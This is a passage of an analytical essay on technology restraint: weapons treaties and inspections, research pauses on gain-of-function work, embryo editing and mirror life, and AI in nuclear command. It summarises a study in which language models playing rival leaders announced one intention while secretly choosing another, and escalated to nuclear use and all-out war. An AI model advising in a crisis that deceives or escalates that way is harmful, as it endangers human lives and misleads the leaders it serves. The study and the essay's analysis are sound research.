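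The American negotiator said that the protocol would "not improve our ability to verify compliance" and would put military and business secrets at risk, according to International Information Programs' *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would Not Achieve its Objectives* (2001). Later that year, the United States was the only country that wanted to end the negotiating group's mandate altogether, the Arms Control Association reported. Ward (2004), however, argues in *The BWC Protocol* that the talks would have failed anyway, because some participating states had never wanted a stronger treaty.

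The American objection had some merit. As Smithson explains, a weapons laboratory looks ordinary from the air, and much of the equipment inside is the same as in a vaccine factory or a dairy. Supporters of the protocol hoped that inspections would make a government that was thinking of cheating less confident that it could hide, though they didn't claim that inspectors would find every hidden laboratory.

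Smithson also gives a good counterexample to the claim that biological inspections can't work. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors exposed a biological weapons program that Iraq had hidden among its civilian laboratories. But this took them about four years, and they had powers that the Security Council had forced Iraq to accept after its defeat and that no government would accept voluntarily.

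### The chemical ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993, came into force in 1997 and has 193 members. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan never signed, and Israel signed but didn't ratify. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague enforces the treaty with a staff of about 500, while the biological treaty has only a support office with a handful of employees.

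The checks begin with each member declaring its chemical weapons, the factories that made them, and the industrial plants that handle certain chemicals. The treaty sorts these chemicals by how dangerous they are and how much peaceful use they have, and sets the strictest limits on those with hardly any peaceful use.

Inspectors routinely check the declarations. They watched members destroy their weapons, and they still visit chemical plants to make sure nobody is diverting materials. The chemical industry supported the treaty and helped design these visits, including ways for a company to protect its trade secrets. American drug companies were much less supportive of the biological protocol.

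A member can also demand a *challenge inspection* of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The accused state may conceal unrelated secrets but can't refuse the visit. Only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's 41-member executive council can stop it. In principle, this kind of inspection could have resolved the suspicions about Sverdlovsk. Yet no member requested one in the treaty's first quarter century. A government that accuses another and finds nothing will look foolish, and may soon be challenged itself.

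Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and destroyed all of it under inspection. Russia, which had the most, finished in 2017, and the United States destroyed its last weapons in July 2023. Both missed the original 2007 deadline, mainly because destroying old munitions safely is slow and expensive. No other treaty has eliminated such a large declared stock of weapons of mass destruction.

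Syria shows the limits of the treaty. In August 2013, a nerve agent attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, more than 1,400 by the American count. Facing the threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the treaty and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but it hadn't declared everything. International investigators later blamed government forces for another nerve agent attack in 2017 and for a chlorine attack in 2018 that killed 43 people. Chlorine has so many ordinary uses, such as purifying water, that no treaty could get rid of it. The inspectors did their job reasonably well. They kept reporting gaps in Syria's declaration and eventually named the culprits, but the main penalty was that Syria lost its voting rights in the OPCW in 2021. Bashar al-Assad's government stayed in power until rebels overthrew it in 2024.

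Assassins have used chemical weapons too. In 2018, somebody poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. They survived, but a local woman later died. The Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny survived a similar poisoning in 2020. The OPCW confirmed the use of nerve agents in both cases. Britain and other governments blamed the Russian state, which denied it. Only months before the Salisbury attack, the OPCW had confirmed that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile, but an assassin needs only a tiny quantity.

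### What the inspectors changed

Inspections probably explain only part of why the chemical weapons ban worked and the biological weapons ban, which had none, failed. They let the United States and Russia watch each other disarm, and neither would have disarmed on trust. But the chemical treaty also came after the Cold War, when both countries had already agreed to get rid of most of their chemical weapons. The Soviet Union would almost certainly have refused such inspections in 1972, when the biological treaty was signed. Better relations made both the inspections and the disarmament possible.

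The weapons' low military value helped both bans. Chemical weapons do little to a modern army with masks and protective suits, and a state with nuclear weapons doesn't need them for deterrence. They are more useful against unprotected people, which is how the Syrian government used them. But a state that gives up a weapon because it works badly may want it back when somebody finds a way to make it work better. Germ weapons looked nearly obsolete to many Soviet officers in the late 1960s, until a new technology gave the program's supporters a fresh argument.

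Inspectors are also much better at finding large stocks than small ones. That is tolerable for most chemical weapons, because a hidden kilogram can do far less harm than a thousand tonnes, but a small sample of a contagious disease could start an epidemic. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* raises a similar worry about AI, that a single powerful system might endanger the whole world, whereas the risks of past technologies mostly grew with the amount that people built. AI Impacts thinks that strong social norms can hold back even very valuable technologies, but it gives the Soviet program as the best example of a government secretly breaking a norm. Al Ramiah and colleagues name the chemical treaty and the OPCW among their models for limiting AI. The OPCW's record on large stocks is encouraging for such a plan, but enforcing a ban on AI that could do unlimited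 harm might require catching the first violation.

### The talks in 2026

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are again trying to strengthen it. A working group has spent four years preparing recommendations for the treaty's next review conference, in 2027, and verification is one of its seven subjects. The group had five days of negotiation left when its ninth session ended in August 2026, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Delegates had moved closer to agreement on a new body to review scientific developments. They were still arguing over whether states may restrict exports of biological materials and equipment, which poorer members want for medicine and farming. The treaty's members decide by consensus, so a single government can block the whole package.

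According to *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (The Brussels Times, 2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the working group in December 2026 that the treaty still provided no way to verify compliance, and warned that AI was making biological weapons easier to develop. In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, Khotcholava (2026) argues that any new measures should also cover threats to agriculture and equipment. Lewis (2026), however, calls proposals for an international agreement on the use of AI to make such weapons "disconnected from reality" in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*.

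The United States, which rejected the protocol in 2001, has proposed using AI to enforce the ban. In September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would pioneer "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He didn't explain how it would work. An AI system could plausibly compare scientific papers, equipment sales, satellite pictures and governments' declarations, and flag inconsistencies. This might have helped expose Biopreparat, which bought equipment abroad and employed thousands of scientists who did suspiciously little civilian work.

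But governments that don't trust each other would all have to trust such a system, and they would want to know who had trained it and on what data. It would also depend on information that a cheating state was trying to hide or falsify. In 1979, American analysts had satellite pictures and reports of an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. Their suspicions were correct, but they couldn't prove them because the Soviet government wouldn't let them into the city. The treaty still gives inspectors no right to enter a suspicious laboratory.

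## Pauses in the life sciences

In 1974, some of the Western scientists who had invented genetic engineering asked each other to pause work on it, while the Soviet government was planning to use it in weapons. Their pause is the most famous case of scientists restraining themselves, and biologists have tried to repeat it several times since, with mixed results. The latest attempt concerns mirror life, a kind of organism that nobody has made yet and that might endanger nearly all living things.

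### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different organisms. In 1971, the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumors in rodents into a species of bacteria that lives in the human gut. Other biologists asked him what would happen if the bacteria escaped and spread cancer. He couldn't rule it out, so he postponed the experiment.

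Within two years, the methods had become easy enough for many laboratories to use. The US National Academy of Sciences asked Berg to lead a committee on the risks, and in July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. They had no power to enforce the request, and several of them were delaying their own work in a highly competitive field in which Berg later won a Nobel Prize.

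In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference center on the California coast. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the estimated danger. For the riskier experiments, scientists would need sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. A few experiments remained off limits. The full pause had lasted about seven months.

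The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976. NIH (2026) describes them as a condition of its awards, so they apply to the institutions it supports. Companies could legally ignore them, although most promised to comply. Congress considered extending the guidelines to companies, but many scientists lobbied against the bills and none passed. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments for several months, then made the guidelines binding on every laboratory in the city, public or private.

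NIH began loosening its guidelines on recombinant DNA research in 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. By then companies had a financial interest in the research, and one of them, the newly founded Genentech, had used bacteria to make human insulin. Government scientists had also tested one of the feared scenarios in mice and found very little danger, and no recombinant organism had made anybody ill. Both the money and the evidence favored loosening the guidelines, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

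The guidelines have lasted half a century. In August 2026, NIH proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biohazards while removing "red tape for low-risk research" (*Request for Comment*, 2026).

Berg later said that scientists everywhere had observed the pause. He couldn't have known that Biopreparat, the civilian front for the Soviet germ weapons program, was starting up at the time.

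### Research that makes viruses more dangerous

In *gain-of-function* research, scientists alter a virus or other pathogen so that it gains an ability, such as spreading more easily. They hope to learn which natural viruses might start a pandemic, and to prepare vaccines. In 2011, two teams revealed that they had made a deadly bird flu spread between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. After an outcry, flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to stop such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

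Experts' estimates of the danger from the same kind of laboratory differed by a factor of millions. In 2014, Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such work in a single laboratory had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the ferret teams, replied that this would happen less than once in 33 billion years.

In the summer of 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of its own staff to live anthrax, and somebody found forgotten vials of smallpox in an NIH storeroom. After these incidents, the White House stopped new funding that October for experiments likely to make influenza or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more dangerous. The pause initially halted 21 projects, but NIH later let 10 continue.

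The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a system for a federal panel to weigh the risks and benefits of the most worrying proposals before NIH could fund them. The panel saw only a handful of projects over the next several years because it reviewed only what the funding agency chose to send it. NIH had also decided during the pause that the restrictions didn't cover a grant supporting research on bat viruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. People still dispute whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory, but the suspicion that it did turned an argument among specialists into a political cause.

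On May 5, 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to write a stricter policy. They missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) appeared on July 20, more than ten months late. It prohibits federal funding for research that is meant to make a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, or has a substantial risk of doing so, if the result could seriously harm society. A new independent board will review borderline projects. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya called the policy the first "explicit prohibition" on such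 research.

Researchers must first judge for themselves whether their work falls under the ban. They have an obvious reason to answer no, so the board may audit up to a quarter of those answers each year. A scientist or an institution can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years over a false answer.

The definitions are vague enough to argue over, and even some scientists who favor tighter regulation fear they will make the rules less clear, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objects to the ban itself. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, argued in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should pay for safer facilities and training instead of risking the loss of research that helps detect and treat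 disease.

In December 2026, the 2025 suspension and the new policy overlap. Agencies had until mid-November to issue detailed guidance to research institutions, although another passage of the policy gives them until January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps flagged projects paused until the guidance and the review board are both in place.

### What a funding rule can't reach

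In the July policy, the government declares that scientists should not do such research "domestically or abroad in any circumstance". But the ban is a condition of federal funding, so it covers only research that the American government pays for. A company or a rich donor could legally fund the same experiment, unless the pathogen is on a federal list of especially dangerous agents. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) confirms that federal policy generally doesn't cover other private research.

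The U.S. government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such research would require a new law. For now, it uses its funding to influence some research it doesn't pay for. A university that receives federal life sciences funding must also report risky work funded by others. Institutions that receive none are "strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight, and refusing could count against them if they later apply for federal funding.

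Abroad, the rule applies only to research that receives American funding. NIH had helped pay for Fouchier's ferret experiments in Rotterdam, so it had some influence over a Dutch laboratory. A foreign laboratory funded by its own government can carry on as before. The new policy also ends American funding for life sciences research in "countries of concern", such as China. That may keep American taxpayers from financing a disaster, but the government also gives up any chance to set safety conditions for those laboratories.

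### Editing embryos

Embryo editing threatens far fewer people than a pandemic virus, so it is a weaker parallel to a technology that could do unlimited harm. The case is useful mainly because one scientist openly defied a worldwide consensus.

Scientists can use gene-editing tools such as CRISPR to change the DNA of an embryo in a dish. If a woman then carries that embryo to birth, the child may pass the change on to their descendants. In 2015, the organizers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to start such a pregnancy until the safety problems were solved and society broadly agreed to it. They had no means of enforcing this.

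At the next summit, in Hong Kong in November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui claimed to have edited the genomes of twin girls, Lulu and Nana, to make them resistant to HIV. Foong (2025) recounts the case in *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*. Several foreign scientists had known of He's plans, and some had objected in private, but none had alerted the public. A third edited child was born the following year. In December 2019, a court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison for practicing medicine illegally.

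Few scientists defended He, but the field disagreed about whether to adopt a formal moratorium. In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists, including some of CRISPR's inventors, asked governments to rule out pregnancies with gene-edited embryos for about five years (Reints, 2019, *Scientists Call for an International Moratorium on Heritable Genome Editing*). There was no global moratorium, but many countries already had their own laws. The Genetic Literacy Project's *100+ countries have outlined legal restrictions on editing human embryos* (2021) counts 75 countries that prohibit heritable editing, five of them with exceptions, and none that explicitly permit it.

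In the United States, the restriction depends on an annual spending bill, which Congress has used since 2015 to forbid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to consider any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Like the ban on virus research, this rule limits how public money is spent, but it also binds private companies, because they can't legally run such a trial without the FDA's permission.

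Several companies now hope to change the law or work elsewhere. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) names Bootstrap Bio, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics as companies that were considering embryo editing in 2025. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out. One founder, Cathy Tie, then started Origin Genomics, which aims to prove that the benefits of editing outweigh the risks, according to *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026). Bootstrap Bio may run trials in Honduras, beyond the reach of American regulators, according to a Bloomberg report cited in the Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*.

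Gene editing has improved since He Jiankui used it. Newer methods can change DNA without cutting through both strands, which causes fewer errors. But the tools sometimes edit only some of an embryo's cells, and doctors can safely remove only a few for testing, so an embryo that passes the test might still have serious faults in its other cells.

Parents also rarely need embryo editing. Couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can usually create several embryos and choose a healthy one. Editing would help most where every embryo would inherit the disease. A 2019 analysis of 19 disorders, cited by Undark, found that such cases probably account for fewer than a dozen American births a year. There might be thousands of such couples in sub-Saharan Africa, where sickle cell disease is common. At a 2025 meeting near Berkeley, Max Berry, a biologist who co-founded the company Nucleostream,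 concluded from the small numbers that editing embryos was only for enhancement. He said most people in the room wanted smarter babies. Experts doubt that editing would do much for a trait as complex as intelligence, but a company could sell it to far more parents hoping for smarter children than parents trying to prevent a disease.

In May 2025, three societies that work on cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable human genome editing. They repeated the call that November in response to what they described as commercial efforts to normalize the practice (ISCT (2025), *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*). The biologist Paul Knoepfler asked for a temporary moratorium after a Columbia University team reported progress in editing embryos (Knoepfler (2026), *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations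 on ethical boundaries*). Smith and Hunt also want to wait at least ten years, partly because they see little medical need (Smith and Hunt (2026), *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*).

He Jiankui's case fits the unilateralist's curse, in which one overconfident person can undo everyone else's caution. The consensus didn't stop him, and the authorities punished him only after the gene-edited children had been born. But his experiment directly affected three children, far fewer people than an epidemic would, and other scientists could see what had happened, condemn it and continue to hold back. Nobody is publicly known to have repeated the experiment.

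### Mirror life

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Living things use almost exclusively one form of each, such as left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. A mirror organism would have all of these reversed. Evolution can't produce one from existing life, because it would have to flip every molecule at once, but scientists might eventually build one.

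For years, funding agencies saw building mirror cells as an interesting challenge. In 2019, the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a team that wanted to design and build them, and Chinese and European agencies supported related work, according to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026). Scientists had warned about the dangers as early as 1992, but nobody had studied them thoroughly.

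In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries published a warning about mirror life in the journal *Science*, with a long technical report. Some of them had been trying to make it. Immune systems evolved to recognize natural bacteria and might not detect mirror ones, and neither might the viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check. Mirror bacteria could therefore cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants, and spread through soil and water like an invasive species. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) adds that doctors might, with great difficulty, develop new treatments for people, but that protecting every affected species would probably be impossible.

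The 38 researchers concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They asked funders to refuse to support such work and, according to GMWatch, said that research with this goal should "not be permitted". They wanted research on individual mirror molecules to continue, because these can't reproduce and may make good drugs.

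Mirror life is the closest parallel to giving up a general AI before anyone has built it. The feared harm has no obvious limit, and Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. They expect few reliable warning signs before then. Bostrom's preferred plan for superintelligence, to build it first and then pause to study it, would be reckless for mirror life.

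Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025) argue in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* that diplomats have a better opportunity to control mirror bacteria than they had with nuclear weapons. The United States had already used the bomb twice by the time governments first discussed controlling it. Mirror bacteria are probably at least ten years away, although a determined effort costing $500 million to $1 billion might be quicker.

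Not everyone accepts the warning. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reported one scientist's complaint that the 38 had said too little about how the immune system might respond and about the many existing drugs. At a US National Academies workshop, individual speakers pointed to large uncertainties and to natural barriers that might prevent anyone from making a mirror organism. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, wants laboratories to test whether immune systems would fail to detect mirror bacteria. His center has proposed experiments that could help answer this without bringing anyone closer to making mirror bacteria.

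### Who has acted on the warning

The response so far has been broad but mostly voluntary. Several American funders have said they won't pay for attempts to create mirror life. Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety examined the 2024 analysis and supported its main findings. At a 2025 conference marking fifty years since Asilomar, participants signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it wouldn't pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers concluded in a brief that mirror life "could pose a catastrophic threat to humanity". The Carnegie Endowment, which quotes the brief, has organized an international group to draft policies for preventing mirror life.

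Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. Fady told Ireland he was disappointed that major scientific bodies hadn't at least declared a moratorium on research that would lead directly to mirror life. He considered the moratorium a simple request.

The strongest government measure is in a footnote to the U.S. government's July 2026 policy, which includes the creation of mirror organisms in the research the government refuses to fund. This gives the scientists' request some force in the country with the largest research budget, but like the rest of the policy, it doesn't bind private or foreign laboratories. The policy also doesn't restrict purely computational research unless it involves a foreign entity of concern, so scientists may still use software to design new forms of biological agents.

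Deciding where to stop is harder. One key component would bring scientists much closer to a mirror cell. Some regard it as a red line, while others want it for manufacturing drugs. Fady would prefer that nobody made it, but could accept its use outside cells if scientists never took the next step. Gérard Escher, an adviser at the Geneva foundation GESDA, argued for a few clear, narrow red lines instead of sweeping global rules, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026). Narrow red lines are easier to agree on, but they permit all the work leading up to the prohibited step.

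Ireland reports that the scientists who issued the warning know of nobody still trying to make mirror bacteria. But Kalra and colleagues note that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a mirror cell, and that people might pursue it because they reject the warnings, trust their own safety measures or imagine they could control it as a weapon. They want the United States to promise clearly never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects that others are doing so, and to work openly with China. Many Soviet officials didn't believe Nixon's similar promise about germ weapons, which may be why the team puts so much emphasis on openness and verification.

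### Did restraint cost anything?

| Pause | Who called it | Whom it bound | How long it held | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | 11 scientists | Nobody, legally | About 7 months | Agreement on safeguards at Asilomar |
| Virus research, 2014 | The White House | Recipients of federal money | About 3 years | A new review system |
| Virus research, 2025 | President Trump | Recipients of federal money | 19 months so far | Due to give way to a permanent funding ban |
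| Embryo editing, 2015 | Scientists, alongside national laws | People in countries with bans | About 3 years before He broke it | Still in place, with no publicly known case since He's |
| Mirror life, 2024 | 38 scientists | Since July 2026, recipients of US federal money | 2 years so far | Still in place |

Optimists can point out that small groups of scientists, with no legal power, persuaded most of their profession to stop. They did this before any disaster and, in the case of mirror life, years before anyone could create it. The 1974 pause also didn't ruin the field, which went on to produce insulin, vaccines and a large industry. These pauses are good evidence against the idea that people will inevitably build whatever they can.

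One objection is that the scientists gave up very little. The seven-month pause delayed the genetic engineers' work but lost them hardly any profit, because there was no industry yet. Few companies make money from creating more dangerous viruses. Edited embryos would help only a small number of couples, and WHO sees few foreseeable benefits from mirror life beyond satisfying curiosity. Armies gave up little too, since a plague can infect the side that releases it. The Soviet government did expect a military advantage from biological weapons, and it went ahead with them.

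This reply is mostly right, but it makes restraint sound too automatic. Mirror life was just as useless in 2019, when the National Science Foundation was funding it. The work lost support only after scientists had studied the danger and said publicly that their own project was a mistake. The sacrifices also mattered to the people who made them. Virus researchers lost grants, and some of the 38 gave up a goal they had pursued for years. Scientists could agree because they were giving up relatively little, but somebody still had to persuade them.

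The pauses therefore offer little evidence about what people would do if restraint cost them a great deal of money. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists human genetic engineering as a plausible case of people resisting a valuable technology, but doesn't investigate it. Human genetic engineering would become a much better test of restraint if parents came to believe that editing could give them cleverer children.

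Creating mirror life could become more tempting too. Mirror versions of proteins seem to last longer in the body than natural ones, which makes them attractive as drugs, and mirror bacteria could in theory produce them in bulk. WHO thinks ordinary chemistry could make enough for medical needs. If chemical synthesis proved too slow or expensive, drug companies would have a financial reason to want the bacteria, and scientists would find it harder to persuade others not to create them.

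## AI in nuclear command and in autonomous weapons

Military AI is a harder test of restraint than mirror life, where scientists gave up a research goal, because a government that keeps AI out of its weapons may fear losing a war. It also bears on the checkpoint argument, since one of the five checkpoints is the decision to give an AI access to weapons of mass destruction. Richards and colleagues expected almost everyone to support keeping AI out of the nuclear chain of command. So far they look right about the launch order, but governments have promised much less about the systems a leader relies on to decide whether to give it.

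### Warning, advice and the decision to launch

*Warning* means recognizing an attack. Satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, radars track the missiles later in flight, and officers judge whether the signals show a real attack. *Advice* means telling the leader what seems to be happening and which responses are available. The *decision to launch* is the leader's, and in the United States the president makes it alone. Crews check that the order is authentic, then carry it out. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and less from a nearby submarine, so a president might have ten minutes or less to decide.

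AI could help with any of this work. A president who sees a false report of 200 incoming missiles still has full authority over whether to launch, but the report may largely determine that decision.

On September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow when the Soviet Union's new warning satellites reported an American missile launch, and then four more. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable, but Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought the Americans were unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, he didn't trust the new system, and the ground radars showed nothing. He later said he had been only about half sure. Sunlight on high clouds had triggered the alarm because the satellites registered it as the glow of rockets.

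Popular accounts probably overstate Petrov's role when they say he saved the world. He couldn't launch anything himself, and the generals above him might also have waited for radar confirmation. But Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, relations with Washington were terrible, and if he had confirmed the warning, it would have reached frightened people who had only minutes to think.

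A better computer might have recognized the sunlight, which is a good argument for using AI in warning systems. But engineers have no real nuclear missile attacks to train it on, so they would have to rely on simulations, and the next false alarm may come from something nobody thought to simulate. People also tend to trust a machine that is usually right. In Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air defense crews shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen, after their computers misidentified the planes as enemy missiles.

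### The Dead Hand

Soviet leaders also worried that a warning might come too late. In late 1983, the United States began placing Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Soviet planners feared the missiles could hit Moscow within about ten minutes. Such a strike might kill the leadership before anyone ordered retaliation.

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, which entered service in 1985. David Hoffman describes it in *The Dead Hand* (2009). The leadership could activate the system in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and contact with the military leadership was lost, a few duty officers in a deep bunker would decide whether to launch rockets that would fly across the country, broadcasting launch orders to the surviving missiles.

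Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version without the officers, but the government didn't build it. The more cautious version, Perimeter, had a respectable purpose, because a leader who was sure that the country would retaliate after his death had less reason to fire on a doubtful warning. But although the officers in the bunker still controlled the launch, they would have had little to go on except the sensors and nobody to call, so they would have lacked most of what had helped Petrov doubt his computer.

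A Russian commander said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service, and some Americans want a similar system. In a 2019 article for War on the Rocks, *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that new missiles were leaving the president too little time to respond, and that the United States should consider an automated system based on AI. Their proposal drew much criticism, but it arose from the same military pressure that produced Perimeter.

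### Promises of human control

Several governments have promised to keep people in control. On November 16, 2024, President Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress wrote a similar policy into that year's defense act. In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on the subject, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions.

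| Promise | Who made it | What people must control | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint statement, 2022 | United States, Britain, France | Actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons | Which actions are critical |
| Lima statement, 2024 | United States, China | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Warning and advice |
| US defense act for 2025 | Congress | The steps that carry out a president's decision | Most of what happens before the decision; no penalty |
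| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | 118 states | Nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI | What counts as control; not legally binding |

The 2022 statement and the UN resolution come closest to covering what the leader sees. But all the nuclear weapons states opposed the resolution or abstained (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*), so the states that voted for it would not have to change anything. The United States voted no even though its own policy already required human control of a launch, so it presumably objected to outside rules more than to the principle.

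American diplomats made a similar objection to a companion resolution on military AI in general, which passed by 167 votes to 5. The resolution only arranged informal talks in Geneva, but they warned that it could lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. United Nations records show that the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against it.

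Leaders give up little by promising that a machine won't start a nuclear war on its own, because hardly any of them want to hand over that power. They would give up more by promising to keep AI out of warning and advice, since AI could help sort through satellite data in the few minutes available. Such a promise would also be nearly impossible to verify, because no nuclear state is likely to let foreigners read the software in its command bunkers.

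Suppose an AI system filters the satellite data, estimates the enemy's intentions and drafts three options for the president, who picks one. This would keep the Lima promise even if the AI was wrong about the attack and left out the option to wait. The same problem arises in conventional war. Fox News reported that the American military has confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in its 2026 conflict with Iran and says that humans make the final decisions. That may well be true, but the military's statement doesn't show how much the tools had narrowed the options.

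### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Experiments can partly show how a language model would advise a leader. For *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

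Each turn, both models assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's next move. Each then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They picked from 30 verbal descriptions, ranging from surrender through diplomacy and conventional war to an all-out nuclear exchange. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and the opponent couldn't tell it from a deliberate choice. Twelve of the games had a deadline and nine were open-ended.

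The models threatened each other with nuclear weapons in nearly every game and often used them:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, from a minor concession to surrender. The most conciliatory option they did choose was returning to the starting position, which they picked about 7 percent of the time. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other backed down in only a quarter of cases.

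GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most when games had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six open-ended games but in all eight games with a deadline. Someone who tested it only in open-ended games might have called it timid. Payne concludes that developers need to test models under time pressure as well as in different scenarios. That seems right, especially for a job that allows only ten minutes to decide.

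The forecasting errors may matter more than the simulated strikes, because an adviser's job would be to forecast. In one game, Claude was close to total victory a turn before the deadline and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic strike and won. Gemini twice noted signs of danger from GPT-5.2 but still predicted something milder just before all-out nuclear war. Petrov had the opposite problem, a warning that was too alarming, but he also had to decide how much to trust the obvious interpretation.

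However, these games are weak evidence about a real crisis. Payne gave the models characters to play, including a leader with a reputation for unpredictability, and scenarios in which backing down meant defeat. A model that treats this as a game to win may be playing it correctly. Each model appeared only 14 times, so a single appearance changes its percentages by 7 points. Accidents occurred in 86 percent of the games, and Payne's descriptions conflict on whether GPT-5.2 chose all-out war or reached it through the accident mechanism. His main account blames accidents both times GPT-5.2 reached all-out war, though it had already chosen a large nuclear campaign in one case and a final nuclear warning in the other. All three models are also well behind the best ones available in December 2026.

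Payne had no human players for comparison either. People in surveys have also been surprisingly willing to approve nuclear strikes, although no real leader has launched one since 1945. Payne does cite a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, who found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. At the least, these results don't support the hope that a model trained to be helpful and polite will also be cautious when it plays a president.

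### Weapons that choose their own targets

Once switched on, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further action by a person. The US Navy has used one, the Phalanx gun, since 1980. It can automatically shoot down missiles approaching a ship. AI can give similar autonomy to drones that look for vehicles or people. One drone can do only limited harm, so these weapons are a weaker parallel than nuclear command to an AI that could do unlimited harm. But the military case for removing the human is much stronger, because jamming can cut a drone off from its pilot and an enemy's drones may react faster than people can.

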